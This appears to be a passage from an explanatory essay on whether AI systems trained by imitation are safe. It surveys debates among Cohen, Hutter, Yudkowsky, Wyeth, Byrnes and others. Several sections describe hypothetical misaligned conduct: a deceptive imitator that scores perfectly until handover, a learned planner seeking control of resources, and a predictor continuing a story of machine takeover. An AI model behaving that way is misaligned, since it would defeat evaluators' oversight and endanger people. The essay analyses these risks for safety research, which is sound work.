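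It might not take extra bits, though, because short programs can produce very complicated results. Simple rules that give rise to such beings could be shorter than a direct definition of "important and easy to exploit". Cohen and Hutter find this implausible, and add that if it were true, we should suspect that a demon had broadcast our own lives to us. Their reply depends on a judgement about the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

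Gwern Branwen's argument comes from a 2022 short story in which a learner that predicts text comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent machine, and continues the story to its usual ending, where the machine takes over. Cohen and Hutter reply that "people on Earth wrote this" is both true and a better explanation of the data, unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the learner is predicting a human author, who doesn't know how to take over the real world. The author can write that the machine seized every power station, but writing it doesn't make it happen. If the learner's output controlled real tools, a character in the story could still do damage, such as by sending threats or deleting files, but only of a kind that a human author could devise.

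### A planner inside the predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about next. A subroutine that makes these decisions has the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over everyone's resources, so the subroutine would try to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter object that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that a planner can act only on consequences it can model. The simplest model that fits this subroutine's experience is one in which its choices affect only a calculation. To plan a takeover, it would need a model in which its choices also affect the outside world, an effect it has never observed. Detailed knowledge of Earth wouldn't supply that model. A description of Earth might include the computer and the choices it made, but planning requires predictions about choices it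 didn't make.

This argument resembles the goods lift example, except that the lack of evidence about the red button now makes the system safer. The argument is strongest while the learner only watches, because none of its calculations affects what it sees next. After handover, its outputs move machinery and people react. If it continues to train, those reactions enter its data. Ordinary supervised training still doesn't reward a prediction for making later ones easier, so it wouldn't favour a subroutine that exploited this connection, but the data would now contain evidence of the effects.

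Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a learner that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must contain a planner that can do the same, and that this planner might find that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan a bit lazily and don't use every available resource, so a simulation of their planning needn't use every resource either. They also describe planning as a procedure that needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. This procedure might work out which emails a person would send to have some computers manufactured and store that plan in the computer's memory, but nothing inside the predictor sends the emails.

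After handover, the machine does send them, because its job is to carry out the predicted person's actions. The reply then depends on whether the simulated planning has the same goal and limits as the person.

### Good behaviour until handover

The last of the six arguments comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper on learned optimization. A network in training might contain a planner with its own goal. If the planner could model the training process, it would predict people accurately so that training left it unchanged, then pursue its goal after deployment. The paper called this deceptive alignment and argued only that it might happen. Its examples came from reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter had to construct the version for imitation themselves.

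A deceptive imitator is the most direct challenge to testing a learner by watching it, because a good score would be part of the deception. Suppose such an imitator gives the same probabilities as an honest one for as long as the expert is in control. As with the two goods lifts, an evaluator cannot tell them apart from any log. An evaluator who starts with a 1% probability that the imitator is deceptive, and otherwise expects an honest one, will still be at 1% after a billion perfect predictions. The two sides therefore argue about how likely training is to produce such a deceptive imitator.

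Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to think it unlikely. D's planner must represent a world that continues after the next adjustment to the network, and it must identify itself with something that persists through those adjustments. Predicting the next human action requires neither, so we shouldn't expect either to emerge by itself.

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that D could survive training. D must contain a part that imitates people, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would work just as well, so training would tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for something more useful, such as spotting exceptions. The planner can't prevent this, because it has to approve every time to keep the score high, which leaves it no way to control how the parameters change. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify both pictures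 and musicians. If its training continues with pictures alone, its ability to identify musicians will fade.

They don't consider this conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. They expect the planner to fade even if it shares parameters with the imitator, though sharing would complicate the argument. The pressure may also be weak when it matters most, because training makes only small adjustments once the predictions are almost perfect, and an unused ability may then fade slowly.

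Besides checking the score, evaluators could put the learner in control at random moments, with no sign in its input that anything had changed. A learner that can't tell when it is in control can't save its bad behaviour for those moments. But it may soon work out that it is in control from the consequences of its actions, and evaluators can't safely test it with a real opportunity to take over the world. The cautious imitator that acts only when all its shortlisted models agree would also help, provided an accurate model of the person stayed on the shortlist.

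A perfect record can mislead an evaluator even if the learner has no hidden planner. The learner may have an ordinary gap in its knowledge that matters only in situations that never arise while people are in control, such as thousands of fast copies negotiating with one another.

### How close the copy has to be

Before the paper with Hutter, Cohen proposed recording households as they responded to material on a computer, then training a learner to predict their keystrokes. Developers could run many copies of the learner, much faster than the people worked, and perhaps use them to prevent anyone from building a more dangerous machine. The learner would leave a decision to the people whenever it expected to learn enough from their choice.

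One critic replied that a copy accurate enough to be safe is harder to build than a machine that is merely powerful. An agent trained by reward can ignore any detail of human behaviour that doesn't affect its task. An imitator may use much of its capacity to model people's quirks, and it has to get their values right as well as their skills. A reckless competitor might therefore build a powerful machine first. Cohen thought that moderate errors about values would be tolerable, because complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person. Another critic expected the first planner to emerge in training to have somewhat alien values. Further training might then make it better at predicting what people would do without making its values more human.

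Cole Wyeth discusses a similar worry in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, which proposes training a learner to become a working copy of a particular person. Wyeth credits Yudkowsky with the image of an alien actress who has to be cleverer than the person she plays. To act like someone, a program only has to produce one plausible action at a time, but to do well on log loss it has to estimate the probability of the action the person actually took. If that probability were one in a million, a program that could only simulate the person would need about a million runs to see the action once. The best predictor might therefore be a superhuman reasoner rather than a simulation of the person. Wyeth accepts the argument and suspects that imitation with very large networks isn't safe by default.

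He proposes to make prediction easier by giving the learner recordings of the person's brain activity. If the recordings determined what the person would do next, predicting the action would be no harder than simulating it. The recordings would also help with a problem ordinary clones already have, which is that they copy an expert's confidence without seeing the information behind it.

Brain recordings could mislead a learner in the same way as a brake light. A signal from just before a key press may show that the person has already decided, so the learner could score well without learning how people decide, and after handover it would have no recordings to use. Wyeth therefore wants to use increasingly out-of-date recordings as training continues. He also wants to train the learner from scratch, so that it doesn't start out much cleverer than the person. In a later note, he says the biggest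 obstacle is making sure the learner never has to predict the outside world. If the person is waiting for a phone call, for example, the learner may have to predict the caller too.

Even if the copies were perfect, someone would have to decide whom to copy. Commenters pointed out that some people are ruthless, and that whoever owned the computers could abuse the copies without anyone knowing. Wyeth would choose the first people carefully and copy more than ten once the technology had been well tested. If some of them turned out ruthless, the others would have to restrain them. Another commenter expected a fast copy's values to drift from the original's. Wyeth answered that people usually endorse the changes in their values, but the commenter suspected that this is mostly hindsight.

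### Whether a copy could do original work

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a language model trained only to imitate can't reproduce how a person's brain changes over a year of work on a hard problem. The model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it would have to imitate years of learning using only its temporary activations.

Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't go on to solve difficult new problems, because eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who hasn't already absorbed matrices. The model has to interpret the textbooks again for each word it produces, within a fixed number of layers, whereas a student would have changed after a few weeks of study.

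The main objection is that the model can write notes. It can write down a conclusion reached in its last layer, which its first layer can then use at the next step. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words could in principle chain together about a million steps. Byrnes replies that notes are just more textbook text, which the model must also interpret afresh. Each written word also carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from 100,000 words. His critics accept that current models are poor at this kind of learning, but think larger models, or models trained with reinforcement learning, might learn to write notes they can use. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

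In an exchange with Wyeth, Byrnes suggested a more practical test. The chess program AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. Suppose a network learned from a record of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to grandmaster level, a rating of about 2,500. Could it keep improving by itself to 3,500, far above any human, without further changes to its parameters? Byrnes is confident it couldn't. Wyeth thinks a future imitator could, if it had access to a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

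If Byrnes is right, developers who want original work will have to add some other form of learning, and the safety argument for imitation won't cover that learning. In his example, a Pac-Man player copies people who are kind to the ghosts, but if it then learns to increase its score, the kindness will soon disappear. Wyeth wants to avoid this by making the learner imitate the way a person learns, with no other objective. He and Byrnes disagree about whether anyone can do that.

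### When training by reward follows

Developers train the leading language models to predict people's writing, then train them further with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter's main argument doesn't apply to the second stage, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores best, whether or not a person would do it. They make this distinction themselves, and urge regulators to restrict agents trained to plan over long periods, but not to place the same burden on imitators. Christiano's conservative standard also stops applying once developers reward results that the expert couldn't have achieved.

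Several of the replies to the six arguments become weaker too. Human data contain no examples of optimal planning, but reward can favour plans that are better than any human's. An agent that sends commands and reads the results has plenty of evidence that its choices affect the world, and reward that depends on a long series of actions reinforces its use of those effects. Deceptive alignment was originally an argument about systems of this kind. If a planner helps to earn reward, a constant "yes" couldn't replace it. Branwen's machine could draw on abilities that no human author has.

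The risk from Christiano's broadcasting beings arises in the predictor itself, so later training by reward doesn't create it and may not remove it. Byrnes's objection about original work is specifically about imitation, so a reward-trained model that succeeded at such work wouldn't refute it, because the reward training could have supplied what imitation lacked.

A reward-trained system that started as a predictor may still be more humanlike than one that learned from reward alone. Developers try to preserve the resemblance by penalizing the system for departing from the original predictor, but Cohen and colleagues showed that when the predictor is a Bayesian imitator, the penalty becomes unreliable for a capable enough agent. A little training by reward might leave most of the human habits intact, but these arguments don't establish how much reward training would erase them.
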